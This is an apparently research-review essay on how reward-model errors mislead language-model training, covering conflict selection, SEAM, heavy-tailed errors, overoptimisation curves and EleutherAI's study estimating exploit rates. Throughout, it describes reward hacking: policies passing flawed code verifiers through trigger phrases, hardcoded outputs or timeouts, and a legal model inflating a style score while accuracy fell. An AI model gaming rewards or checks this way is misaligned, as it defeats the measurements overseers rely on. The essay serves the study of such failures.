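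Liu and colleagues tested the method on safety and helpfulness. For safety they used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 82,000 comparisons between answers, labelled with 19 categories of harm. The policy was the open model Pythia-6.9B, fine-tuned on data from seven of the categories. The scorer was the much smaller Pythia-1B, trained on eight categories, one of which was also in the policy's training data. They chose this split so that some categories would be seen by only one model and some by neither.

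For helpfulness, they used conversations Anthropic had collected. They trained the policy on 30 per cent of these and the scorer on another 30 per cent, with a 10 per cent overlap in prompts.

All feedback in the experiments came from models, not people. A larger reward model acted as the oracle for each task and supplied the labels. In separate runs, GPT-4o supplied them instead. The same larger reward models then rated the trained policies. The main comparison used eight answers per prompt, one round and no limit on the labelling budget.

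Training the policy on the original scorer with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, gave an average safety cost of 3.92 (lower is better) and a helpfulness reward of −2.32 (higher is better). RSO, an existing method that filters sampled answers by the original scorer's rewards, reached 2.84 and −1.02. The table compares conflict selection with random selection of the same number of answers, using labels from the oracle reward models.

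| Task | Threshold δ | Random selection | Conflict selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety cost (lower is better) | 1.4 | 2.27 | 1.59 |
| | 1.5 | 2.29 | 1.60 |
| | 1.6 | −0.64 | −2.90 |
| Helpfulness reward (higher is better) | 1.0 | 0.22 | 2.33 |
| | 1.2 | 0.51 | 2.31 |
| | 1.5 | 1.03 | 3.36 |

Conflict selection did better than random selection in all six comparisons, and in all six corresponding comparisons with GPT-4o's labels. At the strictest thresholds, however, random selection achieved about two thirds of the total improvement over plain PPO in safety and about three fifths in helpfulness. Most of the benefit therefore came from adding new labels, regardless of how they were selected.

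Liu and colleagues also note that results improved as δ rose, even though a higher threshold selects fewer answers. They take this as evidence that the strongest conflicts are the most informative. But random selection improved too, and δ affects it only by setting how many answers it picks. In the safety task, random selection's cost fell by 2.9 as δ rose from 1.5 to 1.6, more than the 2.3 gap between the two methods at 1.6. Training may have worked better with fewer labels, or results may vary a lot from run to run. The results table has no error bars, so it is hard to tell.

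Another concern is that the same reward model both supplied the labels and judged the outcome. A scorer trained on its labels could learn its quirks and then score well because of them. The runs with GPT-4o's labels largely remove this concern for the comparison between methods. In the safety task at the strictest threshold, conflict selection reached −3.53 and random selection −1.46, both better than with the reward model's own labels. But GPT-4o is still a stand-in for people, and the method is meant to decide which answers people should see.

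The conflict measures after training are harder to interpret. In the safety task, conflict selection at a threshold of 1.4 left an average PACS of 0.0003 and an average rank correlation of 0.0019, both calculated against the oracle's rewards. If the standardised values matched that closely, the rank correlation should be near 1. The low PACS may instead reflect a loss of variety in the trained policy's answers. If the policy gave nearly identical answers each time it was given the same prompt, there would be nothing to standardise or rank, and both measures would move towards zero.

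### How far the comparison with random selection generalises

Later work gives reason for caution about the wider claim that choosing examples cleverly beats choosing them at random. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained four recent models of up to 7 billion parameters with an online form of DPO, in which the current policy generates answers and a judge labels pairs of them. They compared random pairs with pairs chosen by an active method, which picks the prompts on which the policy is most uncertain and then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward.

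The active method gave little or no consistent improvement in win rate, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. It helped most where training was unstable. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a safety-specific judge, random selection lowered accuracy on standard benchmarks by an average of 9.6 percentage points, while active selection left it unchanged. The standard deviation under random selection was 15.9 points because only some runs collapsed.

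This does not refute Liu and colleagues, because the two studies selected examples by different rules and used the labels differently. In the DPO experiments, the labels trained the policy directly. In the conflict experiments, they repaired a scorer that lacked data on whole categories of harm, so the choice of examples mattered much more. This difference also suggests that the advantage over random selection could be smaller for a scorer with fewer gaps. Oh and colleagues also found that policies trained with a weak judge could win more than 90 per cent of comparisons scored by that judge while losing over 10 points of benchmark accuracy. Liu and colleagues' main comparison reports rewards and conflict measures but no similar check on general ability.

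### Whether a conflict implies ignorance

The idea of asking people about disagreements predates language models. *Active Learning with Multiple Views* (Muslea, Minton and Knoblock, 2011) describes Co-Testing, a method for tasks where two separate sets of features are each enough to learn the right label. For instance, a program that sorts web pages might use either the words on a page or the words in the links that point to it. Co-Testing trains a classifier on each set, finds the pages that the two classifiers label differently, and asks a person to label one of them. At least one classifier must be wrong about that page, so the person's answer always corrects a mistake.

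That guarantee holds only if both classifiers predict the same thing. A base model and a scorer predict different things, so both can be accurate about an answer with a high PACS. A person who judges that answer may then have no error to correct.

The Co-Testing work does suggest a more modest role for the base model. Muslea and colleagues also use weak views, sets of features from which one can learn only a concept broader or narrower than the intended one. Fluent text on the right topic is a broader category than good answers, and a base model is well suited to recognising it. A very low probability from the base model could help reveal that a high score went to gibberish, but it would be much less useful for choosing between two fluent answers.

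Even when both models address the same question, a conflict is better evidence that only one of them lacks knowledge than that both do. The design of the safety experiment allows a rough calculation, if we assume that a model always judges answers correctly in the categories it was trained on and guesses at random in the others. If both models had the relevant training, they would never disagree. If only one or neither had it, they would disagree half the time, because at least one would be guessing.

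If the shared category is one of the scorer's eight, 13 of the 19 categories had been seen by exactly one model and five by neither. If all categories were equally common and models guessed at random on those they hadn't seen, the five that neither had seen would account for 5 in every 18 conflicts, or about 28 per cent. Real models don't guess at random, though, and two from the same family may well make the same wrong guess. They would then conflict less often on categories neither had seen, and the share would be below 28 per cent.

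This weakens Liu and colleagues' explanation more than their method. Someone who sees only the two numbers can't tell complementary knowledge from shared ignorance, so asking a person is sensible in either case. The conflict score doesn't help distinguish them, because it measures how far apart the two models are but not which of them is wrong.

### Conflicts that matter more than others

PACS is an absolute value, so it also hides the direction of a conflict. An answer that is probable but poorly rated can have the same score as one that is improbable but highly rated, although training treats them very differently. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* derives part of the difference in a simplified model of policy training. In the simplest version, where learning about one answer doesn't affect any other, an answer's raw score inside the policy (its logit) changes at the rate

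$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. An answer with a reward below the average is pushed down, and the average only rises during training. It therefore makes little difference whether the scorer has rated a poor answer as bad or as terrible. A reward that is wrongly too low does real damage mainly when it falls on one of the best answers.

Suppose the average reward is 0 and an answer deserves −0.5. If the scorer gives it −2, the mistake hardly matters, because training still makes the answer less common. If the scorer gives it +1, the mistake is the same size, but training makes a bad answer more common. If PACS kept the sign of the difference, a developer could at least review overrated and underrated answers separately.

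The most urgent mistake to fix is a high reward for a bad answer that the policy already gives often. This mistake produces no conflict, because the probability and the reward are both high.

Very rare answers are missing for a different reason. With eight samples per prompt, a type of answer that the policy gives once in a thousand samples has a 0.8 per cent chance of appearing. The "improbable" answers in a conflict are therefore only less probable than the other seven, and would seldom include the highly unusual behaviour that Laidlaw and colleagues found in their reward-hacking policies. Repeated rounds offer some protection, because if training on an overrated answer makes it common, the next round will sample it. By then, however, its high probability may match its high reward.

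### Dropping prompts where the scorer fails

Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *It Takes Two*, concentrate on mistakes about answers that the policy is likely to give. They first trained ten policies and ten reward models on different amounts of data, using Llama 2 7B and questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, then ran reinforcement learning with every pairing. Better policies and better reward models improved the results up to a point, beyond which improving either made no difference.

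Both kinds of model did well when tested separately. The best reward model could tell good reference answers from poor ones on the training questions, and the policies answered those questions about as well as any others. Problems appeared when the reward model rated the policies' own answers. The researchers had two policies answer each of 1,000 questions and asked computer science experts which answer was better.

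Their abstract puts the reward model's rate of disagreement with these people at 35 per cent, but their account of the experiment puts it at approximately 40 per cent. The higher figure is closer to the results of a further test. The reward model matched people's choices 60.5, 60.7 and 60.4 per cent of the time with base models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so larger models didn't help. Random guessing would match 50 per cent of the time. Some of the mismatch may also come from the people, since Ziegler and colleagues found that they often disagreed with their own labellers.

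When the researchers removed the questions that had produced a mismatch, training gave better results. Since this required human judgements, they designed an automatic measure called SEAM. For each question, it takes a good reference answer $y^+$ and a set of worse answers $y_i$, and adds up

$$\text{SEAM}(x) = \sum_i \pi(y_i \mid x)\, \max\big\{r(x,y_i) - r(x,y^+),\, 0\big\}$$

A worse answer counts only if the scorer rates it above the reference answer, and it counts for more if the policy is likely to give it. Suppose the scorer overrates one bad answer by 3 units, but the policy gives it only once in a million tries, so it adds 0.000003 to the sum. The scorer overrates another bad answer by 0.5 units, but the policy gives it once in a hundred tries, so it adds 0.005. PACS would tend to prioritize the rare answer, while SEAM gives far more weight to the common one.

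SEAM also identifies which side is wrong, because the researchers know in advance that the reference answer is better. They obtained the worse answers in three ways, collecting 30 for each question:

- They took good answers to similar but different questions.
- They had GPT-4 write deliberately poor answers.
- They altered answers with adversarial attacks, programs that change words in order to fool the scorer.

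GPT-4's answers gave the most useful measure and the attacks the least useful. The attacks reliably fooled the reward model, but the policy would almost never have written them, since it gave them a log-probability of about −9 to −10 nats per token.

Lu and colleagues then used SEAM to remove the worst 20 per cent of the questions before reinforcement learning. They report that this improved performance by 4.5 per cent, while removing 20 per cent at random made no significant difference. In a second experiment, they kept all the questions and generated extra training examples for both the policy and the reward model from the ones SEAM flagged. This performed 4 per cent better than standard augmentation and about as well as generating extra examples for every question. GPT-4 rated the answers in these tests, and it also wrote the bad answers that the best version of SEAM relied on.

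Removing a flagged question prevents some misleading rewards, but it doesn't fix the scorer, and the policy gets no training on that topic. Adding examples is closer to Liu and colleagues' approach of repairing the scorer. Which questions are flagged also depends less on the particular pair of models than the definition implies. Across three pairs of differing quality, the lists overlapped by 64 to 72 per cent, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance. Many of these questions may be hard for any scorer trained on similar data.

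It isn't clear that weighting by probability produced the gains. To avoid penalising long answers, Lu and colleagues replace the probability with the log-probability per token, which is negative, and they remove the questions with the lowest totals. If they applied the formula as written, this reverses the weighting. An error of 1 unit adds −2 to the total for an answer at −2 nats per token, but −9 for a much less probable answer at −9. They would therefore remove the question with the less probable answer first, although it is the safer of the two under the original definition. In that case, the benefit probably came from finding questions where the scorer made large mistakes.

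More evidence suggests that weighting by probability adds little in practice. To test which reward models lead to better policies, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. One version of reward-model accuracy did not penalize mistaken rankings when all the worse answers scored below the policy's average reward. It usually predicted the outcome of training better than ordinary accuracy did. Weighting the examples by the policy's probability did not consistently help, even though the paper's theory implies that errors on improbable answers barely matter. Even the better measures had a rank correlation below 0.4 with the improvement in the policy.

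## Whether high scores on improbable answers are usually wrong

An improbable answer with a very high score is either very good or badly overrated. Which is more likely depends on whether very good answers are rarer than large scoring errors. Write the score as

$$s = v + e$$

where $v$ is the answer's true value and $e$ is the scorer's error. Suppose that true values follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the error is independent of them. About one answer in 44 then has a true value above 2, and about one in a billion has a true value above 6.

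The table gives the expected true value at several scores for two kinds of error. One is also standard normal, and the other follows Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which resembles a normal distribution near the middle but produces extreme values far more often.

| Score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, Student-t error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
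| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| 12 | 6.0 | 0.3 |

The expected true value is always half the score if the error is normal, but if the error follows a Student-t distribution, the expected true value peaks when the score is a little above 3 and then falls back towards zero.

A score of 12 could come from a true value of 6 and an error of 6, or from a true value of 0 and an error of 12. A true value of 6 is about 66 million times less likely than a true value of 0. A Student-t error of 12 is only about 14 times less likely than an error of 6, so the second explanation is far more likely. With normal error, an error of 12 is so much rarer than an error of 6 that the first explanation is more likely. The difference comes from the shape of the tail rather than the Student-t error's larger variance of 3, because normal error with that variance would still give expected true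 values of 1.5 and 3 at scores of 6 and 12.

Even in the last column, the expected true value never falls below zero, the average for all answers. When the error is heavy-tailed and independent of quality, an extreme score is uninformative, but it is not a sign of a bad answer.

### What heavy tails do to a KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out what follows for training. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if, for every $t > 0$,

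$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\, P(X > x) = \infty$$

In other words, the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Let $Q$ be the distribution of scores under the base model. If $Q$ is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target $M$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a distribution $P$ with

$$\mathbb{E}_P[s] > M \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) < \varepsilon$$

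So a policy can reach any average score while staying arbitrarily close to the base model. In the proof, the policy raises the probability of scores above a high threshold and leaves the other probabilities almost unchanged. If the scores follow the Student-t distribution above, giving scores over 1,000 a total probability of 1 per cent raises the average score to about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. With a threshold of a million and a probability of 1 in 100,000, the average is still about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the scores were normally distributed, the first change would produce a divergence of about 5,000 nats.

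If true values are light-tailed, such a policy gains almost no true value on average, because a tiny KL divergence allows only a tiny change in that average. This holds even if the error is not independent of true value. The corresponding positive result requires the two to be independent and both light-tailed, and true value to have no upper limit. The optimal policy's average true value then grows without bound as the weight on the KL penalty goes to zero.

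Kwa and colleagues concede that a scorer's errors probably aren't independent of the true value in practice, and they show how much this can matter. In their example, the scorer is exactly right about every answer whose true value is below −1 or above 1, but makes normally distributed errors with a variance of 4 on the mediocre answers in between. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet nearly all very high scores go to mediocre answers, because large errors are much more common than equally large true values. The paper says the expected true value approaches 0 as the score rises. The limit should be 1, the top of the mediocre range, but in either case a higher score eventually stops indicating a better answer.

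Kwa and colleagues tested two real reward models for heavy tails, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling alone to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, a standard measure of how slowly a tail shrinks. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

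Sampling reveals little about the far tail, so they also used a method designed for attacking language models to search for high-scoring token sequences. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model, and had a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1 per cent of the time would be about 13 nats from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

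This is indirect evidence against the catastrophic case for these two models. The researchers measured the tails of the score, not of the error, and had no true values to compare the score with. They consider it unusual, though possible, for the error to be heavy-tailed when the score is light-tailed. A better search might also find higher scores. A verifier that returns only 0 or 1 can't have heavy-tailed scores, because they are bounded, so what matters is how often it passes wrong answers.

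### Two failures from sparse data

Even moderate errors can mislead training. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) traces two types of reward hacking to answers that appear only a few times in the preference data. In Type I, the policy learns to give a poor answer that looks good by chance, and in Type II, it unlearns a good answer that looks poor by chance.

Suppose one answer is better than another by one unit of reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person comparing the two still chooses the worse answer about 27 per cent of the time. If nine people compare them, the majority is wrong only about 7 per cent of the time. If only one person does, nothing in the data corrects a mistaken choice.

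Rashidinejad and Tian prove that this can make DPO and several related methods fail in a problem with just three answers and rewards between 0 and 1. In the Type I case, the best answers make up more than half the data, but a single comparison involving a bad answer can leave the learned policy more than 0.15 short of the best available one. This happens with a probability of at least about 10 per cent. In the Type II case, the policy is already the best available before training, and training lowers its expected reward by more than 0.1 with at least the same probability.

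Some of the methods that fail penalise divergence from the base model. Earlier work proved guarantees for one of these methods, but only on the assumption that the preference data came from the base model. Developers often reuse comparisons among other models' answers instead. An answer may then be quite probable under the base model but rare in the scorer's data, or the reverse. Distance from the base model is therefore a good warning of sparse data only when the distribution of answers in the data matches the base model's.

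Rashidinejad and Tian propose a remedy for each failure. Against Type I, their method POWER optimises the policy for a reward chosen pessimistically from those that fit the data, so a poorly supported answer can't win on one lucky comparison. In place of the KL penalty, it uses a weighted form of entropy:

$$H_w(\pi) = -\sum_y w(y)\, \pi(y)\, \log \pi(y)$$

This lets the policy move far from the base model towards answers that the data support. The method counters Type II by gradually adjusting the preference labels during training so that untrustworthy ones stop influencing the policy. The combination beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks that compare chat models' answers. Both benchmarks use language models as judges, so part of the gain could reflect the judges' preferences.

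### Overoptimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the classic measurements of what happens as training keeps raising a score. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so the researchers used the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and called it the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against each proxy.

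The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_1 d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha' - \beta_2 \log d)$$

The constants depend on the proxy, and larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, so the gold reward declined later and more gently. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta_1$ were 0.2, for example, the gold reward would peak at 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

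Gao and colleagues also derived the rule behind the first column of the table above. When true value and error are independent and normal, the expected true value always rises with the score. Their gold reward fell, so their proxies' errors can't have met these conditions. They attribute the fall to answers unlike the proxy's training data. If longer answers are always better in that data, a proxy may learn to reward length and keep rewarding it when extra length no longer helps.

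Kwa and colleagues reach a similar explanation from their own results. The reward models they examined had light tails, so they think the decline comes from dependence between error and quality, meaning that whatever makes an answer badly overrated also tends to make it bad. They don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors instead.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to methods such as DPO. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted win rates judged by GPT-4, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

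### What later measurements add

A theoretical explanation for the best-of-n curve comes from Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. Let $\varepsilon$ be the scorer's root-mean-square error on the base model's own answers. They prove that, up to constant factors and for large enough $N$, best-of-N falls short of a better policy $\pi^*$ by at most

$$R_{\max}\, \frac{C \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N \varepsilon^2}$$

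$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $C$ is small when the base model often gives the answers that are likely under $\pi^*$. As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks because the draws are more likely to include a good answer, but the second grows because they are also more likely to include a badly overrated one.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the scorer is exactly right about 99 per cent of answers but gives the other 1 per cent, which are worthless, a score of 1. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.1. Ten draws include at least one worthless answer about 10 per cent of the time, 100 draws about 63 per cent of the time, and 1,000 draws almost always. If nothing else scores 1, best-of-N picks a worthless answer whenever one is drawn. Huang and colleagues prove that cases like this exist at every large $N$, and that the damage comes from answers with a low base probability. They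 saw this pattern on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where best-of-N at first improved on the base models and then lost accuracy as $N$ grew.

Their remedy replaces the maximum with a weighted draw. It multiplies each answer's base probability by

$$w(y) = \max\!\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta},\, 0\right)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score and $\lambda$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight grows linearly with the score rather than exponentially. If one answer in 1,000 scores 1, the rest score 0 and β is 0.1, the rare answer's share rises to about 1.1 per cent, compared with about 96 per cent under the KL-penalised formula with the same β. Drawing more answers no longer increases the risk, but if the rare answer is correct, the method also loses most of the benefit.

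More recent experiments have found the same rise and fall with other scorers. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn each reward model score into a predicted chance of beating a reference answer. They compared these predictions with how often the policy's answers beat the starting model's, as judged by DeepSeek-V3. The win rate matched the predictions fairly well up to a predicted chance of about 80 per cent, then suddenly fell.

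Ordinary PPO training drove the policy well into this region, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from the starting model's 50 per cent to 0.4 per cent. When Fu and colleagues trained on the predicted chance instead of the raw reward, the win rate reached 75 per cent. Raising the reward gap over the reference answer from 1.4 to 6 adds 4.6 units of raw reward, but raises the predicted chance only from 80 to nearly 100 per cent. Training on the predicted chance leaves the ranking of answers the same, so the scorer still makes its errors, but the policy has less to gain from them.

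The decline also appears with rubrics, lists of criteria against which a judge marks each answer. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical questions peaked at 31.2 per cent on a separate gold measure at around step 240, then fell to about 28 per cent while its proxy score climbed to 72 per cent. On science questions, the gold score fell further, dropping 22 points from its peak.

A theoretical result in *Chasing the Tail* (2025) helps explain why some scorers fail only late in training. Ranking the best answers correctly matters most. If a scorer reversed the order of the best half of answers, early training would look fine, but strong optimisation would lead to an answer of only median quality. Reversing the order of the worst half would do much less harm.

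Best-of-n performance doesn't always decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that it can't decline if the scorer merely overrates every answer by the same amount. Citing Khalaf and colleagues, the paper lists other possible patterns, including steady improvement, immediate decline and a decline followed by improvement.

In all of these experiments, scores rise during training while the answers' probabilities under the base model fall. A decline in answer quality therefore doesn't show whether the scorer fails at high scores in general or mainly at high scores on improbable answers.

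### Estimating exploits before they become common

An overoptimisation curve turns down only after the policy has found the scorer's errors. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, tried to estimate the probability that a model would exploit such errors while exploits were still rare. It built 1,200 programming problems covering 26 kinds of exploit. Each problem has a flawed verifier, a secure verifier and a hint that reveals the flaw. One flawed verifier, for instance, skips all its tests if the program contains a particular phrase. An exploit is a program that passes the flawed verifier but fails the secure one.

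The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on examples of some kinds of exploit, and checked at intervals how often it used other kinds. They also estimated these rates by importance sampling. This technique draws samples from a second distribution in which the rare event is common, then gives each sample a weight to correct for the change:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\, \frac{p(z_i)}{q(z_i)}$$

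Here $z_i$ is the opening of the model's reasoning, and $p$ and $q$ are its probabilities under the model and the second distribution. $E_i$ is 1 if the model then produces an exploit and 0 otherwise.

The estimate is only as good as the openings. EleutherAI produced them in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on exploits with no reasoning attached.
2. Have the copy reason about each problem before answering.
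3. Give the first few words of that reasoning to the original model, and let it continue.

At the first checkpoint, five-word openings had an average log-probability of −15.8 under the model, equivalent to a probability of about 1 in 7 million, and led to an exploit 4.1 per cent of the time. If the copy produced such an opening 1 per cent of the time, each resulting exploit would add only about 0.000014 to the sum. Openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 were less probable, at −28.8, and led to exploits 0.5 per cent of the time.

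The researchers compared the estimates with rates from repeated sampling:

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate | Measured rate divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 | about 97,000 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.003 | 60 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 | 90,000 |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 | 35 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 5.5 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. The ratios that EleutherAI printed for checkpoints 6 and 25 imply a shortfall ten times larger than its own rates do. The first measured rate comes from two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, but the uncertainty from so few exploits is tiny compared with a shortfall of nearly 100,000 times. A probability can't exceed 1, so the estimate of 1.4 shows how unstable the weights can be.

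The estimates fell short because the method's openings discussed exploiting the verifier from the start, while most early exploits followed ordinary reasoning that happened to end in exploitative code. Of the 56 exploits at checkpoint 15, 62.5 per cent had no exploit-related words in their reasoning, compared with 16.7 per cent of the 192 at checkpoint 44.

The trend in the estimates predicted exploits better than their level did. From the first few checkpoints, the trend perfectly separated the cases where the exploit rate later exceeded 10 per cent from the others. But most of the negative cases came from models that EleutherAI had trained on unrelated data, which made them easy to tell apart. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show which exploits would emerge under reinforcement learning.

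Although any particular exploit may have a tiny probability, exploits as a whole appeared about once in 3,400 attempts at the first checkpoint. At that rate, a training run with 320,000 attempts would include about 90 exploits.

### Hacks that are already probable

Some answers that wrongly receive high scores are common from the start. Two of EleutherAI's ten test categories cover programs that hardcode the expected outputs and programs so slow that the verifier times out and passes them. EleutherAI left both out of its main analysis because they often result from poor code with no attempt to cheat. Base models also tend to agree with the user, which may be another example.

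*Better Call Reward* (2026), on legal reasoning, describes a clearer case. Its measure of how lawyerly an answer looks rose from 0.84 to 0.98 during training, close to the maximum, and answers grew by an average of 86 words. Accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on only 4. Training seems to have amplified a style that was already common.

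The case shows that a rewarded style can be common at the start of training, but not that the policy barely changed. Between steps 15 and 45, accuracy on 84 questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent, while the logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01 nats. That figure is probably an average per token, in which case the divergence over a 200-token answer would be more than a nat. If it covered whole answers, it would be too small to explain the fall, because a divergence of 0.007 nats can change the probability of any outcome, including a correct answer, by at most about 6 percentage points. With only 84 questions, some of the fall may also be chance.

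These hacks are consistent with the claim that high scores on improbable answers are usually wrong, but a filter that removed every high-scoring improbable answer would not catch them.

### The measurement that would decide the matter

To test the claim directly, one would hold the score fixed and see whether true quality changes with the base model's log-probability:

$$m(s, \ell) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,v \;\big|\; \hat r(x,y) = s,\ \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) = \ell\,\big]$$

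*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an invented example. One answer has a base probability of 0.49, a score of 0.62 and a true quality of 0.9. Another has a base probability of 0.02, a score of 0.64 and a true quality of 0.4. The scores are nearly equal, but the improbable answer is much worse. If real high-scoring answers followed this pattern, a low base probability would be a good reason to distrust the scorer. If their quality didn't vary with base probability, the base probability would add no information about quality beyond the score. If the improbable answers were better, training should favour them.

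Low scores can help distinguish noisy scoring of improbable answers from systematic overrating. Suppose true values are standard normal for both probable and improbable answers, and the scorer's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 for probable answers and 2 for improbable ones. At a score of 2, the expected true value is 1.6 for a probable answer and 0.4 for an improbable one. At a score of −2, the expected values are −1.6 and −0.4, so noisier scoring reverses the difference, and the improbable answer is better on average. If the scorer instead systematically overrated improbable answers, they would be worse than their scores suggest at every level.

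None of the studies above reports this measurement. The calibration curve from Fu and colleagues relates the score to the win rate without separating answers by base probability. Gao and colleagues suggest in a footnote that one could measure the gold reward achieved at each proxy score, but those results would also need to be separated by base probability.

Comparing the quality of more and less probable answers with the same score takes only about 400 judged answers in each group. That gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations at the 5 per cent significance level. The comparison should use answers of similar length to the same prompts. It should also record how many similar answers the scorer's training data contained, to separate the effect of sparse data from that of a low base probability.

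Finding enough improbable answers with high scores is harder, because random sampling from the base model rarely produces them. Most would have to come from best-of-n sampling or trained policies. The method of finding them could affect the result, because a search designed to exploit the scorer's errors will find worse answers than ordinary training does, even at the same score and log-probability. The result would therefore apply only to the kind of optimisation that produced the answers.

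## Whether the model's confidence counts as evidence against the scorer

When a policy and a scorer disagree about whether an answer is correct, the more accurate of the two is more likely to be right. So the policy's confidence is evidence against a high score only if the policy is accurate enough on that kind of question. The strength of this evidence also depends on how often the two make the same mistakes.

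Yes-or-no questions make this easy to calculate, because exactly one side is right in every disagreement. Suppose the policy is right 90 per cent of the time, the scorer is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The policy alone is right on 18 per cent of questions (0.9 × 0.2), and the scorer alone on 8 per cent (0.1 × 0.8). They therefore disagree on 26 per cent of questions, and the policy is right in 69 per cent of those disagreements. They agree on the other 74 per cent of questions, and both are wrong in 2.7 per cent of those cases (0.02 / 0.74).

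The table adds three other cases. All figures are percentages.

| Policy accuracy | Scorer accuracy | Both wrong | Policy right when they disagree | Agreements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 80 | 2 (independent errors) | 69 | 2.7 |
| 90 | 80 | 6 | 78 | 7.3 |
| 90 | 80 | 10 | 100 | 11.1 |
| 90 | 95 | 0.5 (independent errors) | 32 | 0.6 |

If the policy's error rate is $e_p$, the scorer's is $e_s$, and both are wrong on a share $j$ of questions, the policy's share of correct verdicts in disagreements is

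$$\frac{e_s - j}{(e_s - j) + (e_p - j)}$$

This is above one half whenever the policy makes fewer errors than the scorer, whatever the value of $j$. Shared errors therefore never change which side a disagreement favours. They strengthen the case for the more accurate side and make agreement less trustworthy. A method that uses only conflicts, such as conflict-aware sampling, will miss all the shared errors.

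The accuracies have to be measured on the kind of questions where the policy and the scorer disagree. Suppose the scorer in the last row is right 95 per cent of the time on ordinary answers but only 60 per cent of the time on unusual ones, while the policy is right 90 per cent of the time on both. The policy is then right in 86 per cent of disagreements over unusual answers, compared with 32 per cent over ordinary ones.

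### What counts as confidence

A policy is surer of some answers than of others. If it gives its answer a probability $c$, this probability is calibrated, and the scorer's errors are independent of the policy's, then after the scorer disagrees the odds that the policy is right are

$$\frac{c}{1-c} \times \frac{1-a}{a}$$

where $a$ is the scorer's accuracy. With a scorer that is right 80 per cent of the time, a policy that was 99 per cent sure is still right about 96 per cent of the time. A policy that was only 60 per cent sure is right about 27 per cent of the time. The break-even point is where $c$ equals $a$.

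This $c$ is the probability that an answer is correct, which is different from the probability of its text. One way to estimate it is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) defines such a score as the total probability of the different ways of writing "True" as the next token, divided by the combined total for "True" and "False". If "True" totals 0.6 and "False" totals 0.2, the model's confidence is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

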